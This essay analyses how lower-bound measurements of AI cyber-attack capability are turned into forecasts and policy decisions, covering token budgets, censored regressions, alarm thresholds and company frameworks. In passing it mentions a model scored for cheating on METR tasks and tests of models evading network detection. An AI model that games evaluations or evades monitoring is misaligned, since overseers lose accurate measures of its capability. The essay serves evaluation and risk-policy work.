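Even a question about one organization's published number can be hard to settle. Suppose forecasters are asked whether METR will report a 50% horizon above 24 hours. METR's "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview is compatible with either answer, and GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was below or above 24 hours depending on how METR scored cheating. The question has to specify the scoring rule and how a lower bound resolves. Professional forecasters can also get wording wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which announces a three-year panel of AI forecasters, had to be revised after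 an error involving a survey question framed as a prediction of other people's judgements.

Forecasting how AI will perform on AISI's tasks is different from forecasting AI attacks on companies. A forecaster who projects a ten-hour horizon on the tasks is wrong to conclude from this that AI will soon carry out ten-hour attacks on companies. A sceptic is also wrong to expect low benchmark scores because few companies have reported such attacks.

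### Why the measured trend is not a bound

Let h be the horizon that an evaluator measures and H the horizon that the best available methods would give. If g is the factor between them, then H = g × h. Taking logarithms to base 2 and comparing two dates gives:

true doublings = measured doublings + change in log₂ g

If a lower bound is valid, g is at least 1, but it may still grow or shrink over time. Measured growth is accurate only if g stays constant. It understates true growth if g is growing and overstates it if g is shrinking.

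Progress looks slower than it is when the gap between measured and actual capability widens. AISI's token cap widens this gap because newer models gain more from extra tokens, so the cap hides more of what they can do.

Progress looks too fast when the gap between measured and actual capability narrows, for example because evaluators have become better at testing. Peters (2025), in *extending cyber task horizons*, reports a 50% horizon of 6 minutes for the best models measured in June 2025, with a single attempt at each task. About eight months later, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 came out, and Lyptus Research measured horizons of roughly three hours for them, as The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports. Joining these two results gives 30-fold growth, or a doubling every seven weeks. But Lyptus's trend since 2024 doubles every 5.7 months, which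 would give only 2.6-fold growth over the same period. Differences in tasks, time estimates and budgets probably explain most of the remaining factor of 11.

The gap can also narrow while the protocol stays the same. McFadyen and colleagues found on all five of their non-cyber benchmarks that newer models gained less from splitting a token budget among ten independent attempts. If cyber tasks behave similarly, a trend based on single runs overstates growth in what repeated attempts could achieve. The token cap on those runs has the opposite effect, because it hides some of the growth in what longer runs could achieve, and nobody has measured the net effect.

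On The Last Ones, the effect of a larger token budget seems to have grown and then shrunk from older to newer models. By McFadyen and colleagues' criterion, three of the five models they examined were still improving at 100 million tokens. Of the other two, the oldest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, probably lacked the skill to go further, and the newest, Mythos Preview, had already completed most of the range.

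Valid lower bounds can overstate growth only by a limited amount. Since g can't fall below 1, the measured series can gain at most log₂ g₀ extra doublings, where g₀ is the gap at the start. A sevenfold starting gap allows at most 2.8 extra doublings, however long the series runs. Understatement has no such limit, so a long, consistent trend through lower bounds is more likely to be seriously too slow than seriously too fast. The limit is less useful over a single year, because 2.8 doublings is more than a year's growth at a doubling time of 4.7 months, and nobody knows the starting gap.

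### Six months ahead

AISI's fits show how much the token budget matters to a forecast. At the frontier, the 80% horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. For the doubling times, The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* gives 67 to 91 days at the smaller budget and 40 to 50 days at the larger. The midpoints are 79 and 45 days. Over six months, or 183 days, they give:

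2 × 2^(183/79) ≈ 10 hours

14 × 2^(183/45) ≈ 235 hours

The whole ranges give these projections:

| Token budget | Slowest doubling time | Midpoint | Fastest doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 8 hours | 10 hours | 13 hours |
| 50 million | 177 hours | 235 hours | 334 hours |

The sevenfold gap between the budgets grows to more than twentyfold only because the doubling times differ. These ranges also leave out any error in the starting horizons, and the 14-hour starting horizon is an extrapolation.

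The midpoints imply that the trend is 76% steeper at the larger budget, whereas AISI's summary puts the difference at about 60%. The Decoder's ranges are consistent with both figures. With AISI's figure and a doubling time of 79 days at the smaller budget, the second projection would be about 180 hours.

At AISI's older doubling time of 4.7 months, the 2-hour horizon grows to just under 5 hours after six months. The choice of models to include therefore changes the projection by a factor of two, even at the same token cap.

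Ten hours is a reasonable central forecast for the smaller budget, with a range of perhaps 5 to 13. The projection of 235 hours, or nearly six 40-hour weeks of work, is much less credible. In AISI's comparison of human time with the fewest tokens any agent needed, week-long work takes billions of tokens. A run of 50 million tokens would have at most a twentieth of that, so the projection requires models to become far more efficient within six months.

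Extending the trends backwards also raises doubts, because at the midpoint doubling times they cross about ten months before the projection starts. Before that, the larger budget would give the shorter horizon, which makes little sense when extra tokens can only add successes. So the gap can't have been widening at this rate for long, and it may not keep doing so. AISI says its earlier exponential fit is "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law".

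A 235-hour horizon would also be impossible to verify with a suite whose longest task, as of May 2026, took 12 hours. For large budgets, it is more useful to forecast which unsolved tasks or ranges models will complete, and by when.

### Censored points in a trend

A forecaster must also decide how to treat models that a suite could not fully measure. The following invented example has two models on each of four release dates. The true horizons double every four months, and the suite can't measure horizons beyond 6 hours.

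| Month | Weaker model | Stronger model | Recorded for the stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 4 | 1 hour | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| 8 | 2 hours | 8 hours | more than 6 hours |
| 12 | 4 hours | 16 hours | more than 6 hours |

Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons gives a different doubling time for each treatment of the two censored values:

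| Treatment | Fitted doubling time |
|---|---|
| Use the true values, which the evaluator doesn't have | 4.0 months |
| Drop the censored values | 6.6 months |
| Enter them as 6 hours | 5.2 months |
| Model them as "at least 6 hours" | 4.3 months |

Dropping the lower-bound values distorts the forecast most because it removes the strongest recent models and keeps the weaker ones. Recording those models at the suite's 6-hour limit keeps them in the data but treats the limit as their actual result. The bias grows with every new model that exceeds the limit, until the trend seems to level off there.

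The third treatment is a censored regression, which statisticians call a Tobit model. It assumes that the logarithms of the horizons scatter around the line in a bell curve. Each measured model contributes the probability density of its recorded value, and each censored model contributes the probability of a value above the limit. The fit chooses the line and the amount of scatter that maximize

(product of the densities of the measured values) × (product of the chances of exceeding the limit)

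This removes most of the bias in the example but can't recover missing information, so a forecaster can't use it to detect an acceleration beyond the end of the suite. If the newest model's true horizon had been 160 hours instead of 16, the evaluator would still have recorded "more than 6 hours" and the fit would have been identical.

The problem is worse for trends that use only the best model at each date, such as AISI's. In the example, dropping the censored values would leave two models, both at least eight months old. Entering the censored values as 6 hours would give a doubling time of 7.5 months instead of 4.

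METR's result for Mythos Preview should not be modelled as certainly above 16 hours, because its 95% interval starts at 8.5 hours. A forecaster should use the whole interval or, better, fit the results on individual tasks. Runs that reach a spending limit also need care. *FrontierCS 2* counts a run that is still going at a given budget as having no final submission. That is correct when estimating the score at that budget, but not when estimating what the agent would eventually have achieved.

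### How earlier forecasts did

AISI's estimates of the doubling time kept getting shorter. Its November 2025 estimate of 8 months implies 2.8-fold growth in a year, while the later fit, with a midpoint of 79 days, implies about 25-fold growth. Both estimates are for a budget of 2.5 million tokens, so a larger budget doesn't explain the difference. Some of it may come from the newest models' horizons, which are very uncertain at the upper end.

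AISI did not present these fits as predictions, so it would be unfair to count them all as failed forecasts. But it also made forecasts. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports AISI's statement that cyber capabilities advanced faster in 2026 than AISI had forecast, even though it kept raising its forecasts during the year.

AISI made the more specific prediction that Zero Energy would outlast every model released in 2026. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told The Guardian, as Engadget reports. The prediction was wrong, but AISI attached no probability to it, so it is hard to say how badly AISI misjudged the odds. The failure would be much stronger evidence of misjudgment if AISI had been 99% confident than if it had been 60% confident.

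The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts of the longest 80% horizon on METR's software tasks by the end of 2026. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record) and 3 among the public.

The experts' median implies a doubling about every seven months. AISI had calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data, which would give a horizon of 6 hours by the end of the year. According to The Information, METR's latest results imply a doubling every 3.6 months. If the 80% horizon grew at that rate, it would reach about 7.5 hours, more than twice what any of the groups expected. But METR has moved to longer tasks, so the comparison depends on whether the new results can be treated as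 continuing the old series.

Respondents to the same survey forecast when a model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the public 2037. Extending the 4.2-month trend gives early 2027. The experts evidently expected a slowdown. One may still happen, but there was no sign of it in the months after they answered.

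These forecasts and extrapolations were all too low or look likely to be. Their errors aren't independent, because a few strong models released within months of each other account for most of them. The record is a good reason to give fast progress more weight than these forecasters did, but it is too short to support multiplying every forecast by a fixed factor. The NCSC's forecast that open-weight models will reach Astra's level during 2027 will add another case.

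### Sceptics and double corrections

Sceptics argue that benchmark trends overstate the practical effect of AI on cyber security, partly because they measure only offence. RAND notes that AI may also be helping defenders. If attackers and defenders improve equally fast, horizons can keep doubling while the number of successful attacks stays the same.

The skills an attacker needs also improve at different rates. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved more than twice as many of the hard challenges as GPT-5.6 Sol, but scored 52% on evasion, compared with Sol's 51%. Evading detection matters most on a monitored network, so a forecast based on the overall trend would have been too high for such networks. AISI, quoted by Mathur, similarly says of the Astra models that an attacker would still have to get into the network and "avoid or outpace" any team watching it.

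A doubling of the horizon can also sound more dramatic than the change behind it. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes a simple model in which a task has n independent steps and each fails with probability ε. Setting the success rate (1 − ε)ⁿ to 50% gives a horizon of about 0.69/ε steps, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.5% raises the horizon from 69 steps to 138, but it raises success on a 10-step attack only from 90% to 95%. On a 200-step attack, success rises from 13% to 37%. The sceptics' point is therefore stronger for short attacks that models already carry out reliably than for long ones.

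RAND's own results are also evidence against the sceptics. In its research with human participants, novices struggled with the harder capture-the-flag tasks even with eight hours and chatbots from August 2025. RAND now finds that people without cyber expertise can solve all of those tasks with AI agents. The progress has clearly helped people who previously lacked the skill, though this doesn't show that they could attack a defended company.

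Forecasters who take lower bounds seriously can also correct for the same underestimate twice. AISI's 14-hour horizon already includes the gain from raising the budget to 50 million tokens. A forecaster who reads that test results are typically seven times too low and multiplies 14 by 7 gets 98 hours with no new evidence. Applying the same factor to the six-month projection turns 235 hours into about 1,650, or 41 weeks of full-time work. The 45-day doubling time already reflects newer models' larger gains from compute, so raising the growth rate to account for those gains would count them twice.

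Correcting for a budget beyond 50 million tokens is speculative, though it wouldn't be double counting. At the elasticity of 0.65 from AISI's figures, raising the budget to a billion tokens would lengthen the horizon another sevenfold. *When Agents Slow Down* reports that agents kept improving up to 100 million tokens on its four benchmarks, but that the gain from each tenfold increase in tokens eventually shrank. This is a reason to expect less than a sevenfold gain, although none of the benchmarks was about cyber security.

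Downward corrections can overlap in the same way. A forecaster might shorten the horizon because real networks have defenders, then lower the probability of a successful attack for the same reason. To avoid both errors, the forecaster can start from one published score, list what its conditions already include, and make each further adjustment separately, with its own range.

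## Policy decisions based on lower bounds

A forecaster can give a wide range, but a developer or government has to decide whether to restrict a model. A sound lower bound above a capability threshold is reason enough to bring in the planned safeguards. A lower bound below the threshold doesn't show that those safeguards are unnecessary, because the model may still have reached the threshold.

### When to act without a verdict

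In the undetermined case, where the threshold lies above the floor and nobody has a ceiling, one can compare the expected loss with the cost of acting. Let p be the probability that the model has passed the threshold, L the loss that a measure would avoid if it has, and C the cost of the measure. Acting is worthwhile if

p × L > C, or p > C / L

If L is 20 times C, the cut-off is 5%. L includes only the loss that the measure avoids, so if the total loss is 20 times C and the measure prevents a quarter of it, the cut-off rises to 20%.

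The hard part is estimating p. In an invented example, the danger level is an attack that takes a skilled person 40 hours, and a model has a floor of 2.5 hours. Experts estimate how much better methods could lengthen that horizon:

| Gain from better methods | Horizon with that gain | Probability of at least that gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 hours | 60% |
| 4 times | 10 hours | 25% |
| 8 times | 20 hours | 8% |
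| 16 times | 40 hours | 2.4% |

Reaching 40 hours takes a 16-fold gain, so p is 2.4% and the measure isn't worth its cost. The evaluator then reruns the same model with more tokens and reports a floor of 5 hours. It is tempting to start again from the new floor, see that an 8-fold gain would now be enough, and conclude that p is 8%. But the experts had already counted that doubling among the possible gains. The new floor shows only that the gain is at least 2 times, which gives

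p = 2.4% / 60% = 4%

This is higher than before but still below the cut-off. A floor of 10 hours would raise p to 9.6% and justify acting. If the 5-hour floor had instead come from a new model, tested in the same way as the old one, the whole table would apply afresh and p would be 8%. So the same 5 hours can justify restricting a new model but not the old one. (If the gain came very easily, the experts might also decide that their table was too pessimistic about further gains.)

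A failed test lowers p by an amount that depends on d, the chance that a capable model would have shown its ability in that test:

p after a failure = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose the probability p that a model has a capability starts at 10%. If a quick test with a 30% chance of detecting the capability when it is present (d = 30%) finds nothing, p falls only to 7.2%, which still justifies acting. If a thorough test with a d of 90% finds nothing, p falls to 1.1%. Repeating the quick test adds little if the model fails for the same reason each time.

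### How far below the danger level to set an alarm

Safeguards take time to build, so the alarm has to go off before a model becomes dangerous. Let K be the danger level and G the largest gain from better methods, as in the argument for ruling a capability out, and let D be the doubling time. T is the interval between tests plus the time it takes to put safeguards in place. The alarm level is then

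A = K / (G × 2^(T/D))

The second factor in the denominator accounts for stronger models that arrive before the safeguards are ready. For a single model that nobody retrains, only G matters.

This example again uses a K of 40 hours, and it sets G at 7, the gain AISI measured from a larger token budget. If a developer tests every three months and needs two more to install safeguards, T is five months. The alarm should then be set at 2.7 hours using AISI's older doubling time of 4.7 months, or at 1.5 hours using the later midpoint of 79 days. AISI said in December that it had no evidence the acceleration would slow, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*, which is a reason to use the shorter doubling time.

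An alarm set at 1.5 hours would already have gone off for the best models, because AISI put their horizon at about 2 hours under the small budget. A developer who finds this too sensitive should test more often or with a larger budget rather than simply pick a smaller G. Monthly tests would move the alarm to 2.6 hours. Testing with 50 million tokens would remove the sevenfold gain from the margin, and if a factor of 2 remained for better scaffolds, the alarm should be set at 5.3 hours. AISI's figure for the best models at that budget was about 14 hours, so the alarm would still go off, but the decision would involve less guesswork.

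### The EU Code and the companies' thresholds

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a chapter on safety and security, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models. The Code is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The *Overview* gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce the rules by demanding information, gaining access to models or recalling them.

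Under the testing rules, as summarised by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, developers run lighter evaluations throughout a model's life, including after release, and a full risk assessment just before release. The full assessment compares each risk with tiers set in advance and must quantify a safety margin that allows for gaps in the evaluations and for mitigations that might fail. Weak elicitation is such a gap, so a developer that tested with a small budget should need a wider margin. However, the developer estimates what its own tests missed and has an incentive to keep that estimate low.

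The companies' own frameworks focus on defining the dangerous level of capability. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares these thresholds as the companies worded them in 2025. The last column applies three of them to the Zero Energy result.

| Framework | Cyber threshold, shortened | Relevance of Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework v2 (Critical) | Unaided zero-day exploits in many hardened systems, or novel end-to-end attacks on hardened targets | Direct evidence on the second condition |
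| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy v2.2 | Significantly enhancing or automating sophisticated destructive attacks, including hard-to-detect intrusions | Evidence of automation, but not of stealth or destruction |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework v3.0 | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | Little, without an estimate of who would use it and the damage |

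The same lower bound can therefore settle the question under one framework but not another. Google DeepMind's threshold is closest to the decision rule because it refers to expected harm, but it is also the hardest to test.

Jackson and colleagues object that companies treat thresholds as yes-or-no points without probabilities, and use words such as "meaningful" and "sufficient" without defining them. OpenAI's first framework tested whether a model more than doubled the time saved on key cyber tasks, but the company later dropped this numerical test. None of the three thresholds includes a margin in its wording. OpenAI gets a margin from having two levels, and about seven months passed between its first High model and its first Critical one.

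Many frameworks also measure a model's danger against earlier AI systems. Jackson and colleagues warn that this can make growing risk look acceptable. If each of five releases is 20% more capable than the last, no single release looks alarming, but the fifth is about 2.5 times as capable as the model before the series began.

### Matching the test to the attacker

AISI's cap of 2.5 million tokens would cost only about $6 at the token price of GPT-6.2 Astra's median Zero Energy run, and many attackers can spend far more. Few thresholds specify how much an attacker spends. One that does, quoted by Jackson and colleagues, was set by the AI company Magic. One of its conditions describes an attacker with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, who spends three months and $1 million on compute and has a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure.

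An evaluator can't match such an attacker just by repeating a test. Suppose the attacker can afford n independent runs, and a policymaker wants the chance of any success to be at most 5%. If s is the success rate per run, this requires (1 − s)ⁿ ≥ 0.95. After N failures in a row, the evaluator can claim with 95% confidence only that (1 − s)^N ≥ 0.05. The evaluator therefore needs

N = n × ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58n

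An attacker with $1,680 can buy ten runs at $168 each, while the evaluator would need 584 failures, costing about $98,000. For an attacker with $1 million, the evaluator's cost would be $58 million. The evaluator would do better to spend the money on longer runs, better tools and fine-tuning, any of which might produce the one success that settles the question, and to add a safety margin for the remaining uncertainty.

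Criminal groups usually want a profit, so the relevant budget is what an attack would earn or what it would cost to hire someone. Meta's framework uses the hiring cost, testing whether a model can do the job for significantly less than the black-market price. In an earlier assessment of the threat to 2027, the NCSC expected most groups other than the most capable to use or repurpose commercial and open-source models. To estimate what those groups could do, the evaluator should test public versions of commercial models with safeguards on, and open-weight models with any refusals removed.

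A state might steal a model's weights or have a model of its own, and it has experts to work with the model. The right test for this case therefore uses a model without safeguards, a large budget and skilled people. AISI removed the safeguards for Zero Energy, but Help Net Security notes that AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. The result may therefore understate what a state could do with the models.

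### The NCSC's advice on old risk analyses

The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), by Peter Haigh, accompanied the Zero Energy results. Haigh inferred that the newest models could perhaps compromise some UK company networks unaided, but he did not say that AI can reliably defeat hardened organisations.

Help Net Security reports that Haigh based his inference about UK networks on both the test and the security practices that the NCSC commonly encounters. He combined a lower bound on what the models can do with separate knowledge of how weak the targets are, which is a better method than applying the success rate on one simulated network to the whole country. According to Diario TI, he added that defenders could detect such attacks, but that detection helps only if they react in time.

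The broadest advice was to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, and to review risks the organisation had accepted. Many accepted risks depend on the assumption that a long attack on a network takes skilled people. That assumption was reasonable in 2025, because no model had completed even AISI's weakly defended range before April 2026.

Suppose a compromise of a company's old server would cost £2 million, and replacing the server would cost £50,000 a year. If the chance of a compromise is 1% a year, the expected loss is £20,000 a year and keeping the server is sensible. Above 2.5%, replacing it makes more sense. The company doesn't have to know whether AI has raised the chance to 4% or 10%, because the decision is the same. So a lower bound can be enough to make a review worthwhile, even though it gives no estimate of the new risk.

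The year is only a rule of thumb. An analysis from early 2026 may rest on the same outdated assumption, while a bank that already planned for expert attackers in 2025 may have less to change.

Haigh's practical steps include removing needless internet access, patching within hours and disconnecting old systems that nobody can patch or monitor. Most would also help against human attackers. The trade body techUK likewise summarises earlier government advice as steps businesses should take against traditional threats. These measures would therefore have some value even if Zero Energy greatly overstated the danger. However, a hasty patch can break a service, and replacing old systems can be expensive.

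### From test scores to risk estimates

The decision rule requires a probability and a loss, and a test score provides neither. Jackson and colleagues propose estimating them with Bayesian networks. Each node in such a network represents an uncertain quantity, such as the attacker's skill or the quality of the attack code that a model writes. An arrow from one node to another means that the first affects the second, and the analyst uses conditional probabilities to specify how strongly. When there is new evidence about one node, an algorithm updates the others.

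The evidence can come from benchmarks, adversarial testing, past attacks and expert opinion. Because data on AI-enabled attacks may be sparse, Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's estimate as a hypothetical dataset, with a size that reflects the expert's confidence. If an expert says 20% with the weight of ten trials, that counts as 2 successes in 10. After 30 real test runs with 15 successes, the estimate becomes

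(2 + 15) / (10 + 30) = 42.5%

An analyst will underestimate the risk if they treat runs with a tight token cap as a measure of what an attacker could achieve. Suppose the true success rate with a realistic budget is 80%. After 300 capped runs with 150 successes, the analyst's updated estimate is 49%, and they are much more confident in it than before, even though it is only a lower bound.

To avoid this, the analyst can use one node for the success rate under test and another for the rate with the attacker's methods, and link them through a third for the quality of elicitation. The experts' table of possible gains above is one way to fill in that link. The network can't work out the size of the gap by itself, but building it requires someone to write down an assumption that others can dispute and change.

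Multiplying lower bounds across the steps of an attack can also produce a figure far below the true success rate. If an attack needs five steps, each with a true success rate of 90% given the steps before it, the whole attack succeeds 59% of the time. If the measured lower bound for each step is 70%, the product is only 17%. That is a valid lower bound, but too low to guide a decision that depends on the likely loss. Multiplying a lower bound for one step by a best guess for the next is worse, because the product is neither a lower bound nor a best guess.

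Jackson and colleagues illustrate their approach with AI-assisted phishing. They expect the first networks to answer only narrow questions, which seems right. For now, experts would supply many of the numbers, so the main benefit is making the experts' assumptions visible.

### The case against precaution

Restricting frontier models can hurt defenders, who use them too. In Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*, the NCSC's Chichester describes government teams using the models to find flaws that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to find. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with the NCSC, describes using them to harden systems and detect threats. Restrictions can also affect people they don't target. In June 2026, the University of Surrey recounts, the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to get a licence before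 releasing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from domestic ones at short notice, so it disabled the models.

C should include losses of this kind. If a restriction would prevent a loss of 20 but harm the developer by 1 and defenders by 2, counting the harm to defenders raises the cut-off from 5% (1/20) to 15% (3/20). If attackers can already get an open-weight model that is nearly as good, L is also smaller, which raises the cut-off further. A narrower restriction does less damage. For example, OpenAI has Astra refuse a broader range of cyber requests from accounts it considers higher risk, which spares other users the extra refusals as long as the company can tell them apart.

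Critics also object to alarms based on simulations. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that in the real AI-assisted attacks the NCSC has seen, the tools gave attackers no abilities that ordinary attackers lacked. It also reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, attributed the November attack on the Department for Work and Pensions to AI tools, but that the government has not publicly identified the tools or methods.

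This is a fair reason to lower the estimate of L, since attackers may be slow to use what a model can do. It is a weak reason to lower p, because a model can have an ability before anyone uses it in a crime. Waiting for proof from real attacks also means accepting the first losses, and investigators may never find out which model an attacker used.

The most serious objection is that, without ceilings, a rule that restricts whatever "cannot be ruled out" would restrict every strong model permanently. Multiplying a small probability by a huge loss has a similar effect. If L is 10,000 times C, the cut-off is 0.01%. Bringing a 10% probability below that would take failures on four independent tests, each with a d of 90%, and tests that share a scaffold are not independent.

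The objection succeeds against a rule that allows action whenever harm is merely possible. It is weaker against a decision-maker who states the probability of harm (p), the size of the loss (L) and the cost of the measure (C), and says what result would end the measure. When the loss is so large that these estimates are of little use, it helps to choose measures that are cheap or reversible.

Reversible measures are particularly useful while a test is under way. In the following example, p is 10%, a year of restriction causes a loss of 1, and a dangerous model left unrestricted causes a loss of 20 spread evenly over the year. A thorough test takes a month, detects a dangerous model 90% of the time and gives no false alarms. These losses exclude the cost of the test.

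| Policy | Expected cost over the year |
|---|---|
| Never restrict | 2.00 |
| Restrict all year | 1.00 |
| Test for a month, then decide | 0.43 |
| Restrict during the test, then decide | 0.35 |

Restricting first has the lowest expected loss here, even though the model is probably safe and the restriction will usually end after a month. OpenAI took a similarly temporary measure when it paused some of its reinforcement-learning training for two weeks. The company used the time to harden its research environments and expand monitoring, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). A developer that publishes a model's weights can't restrict them later, so it has to run the thorough test before release.
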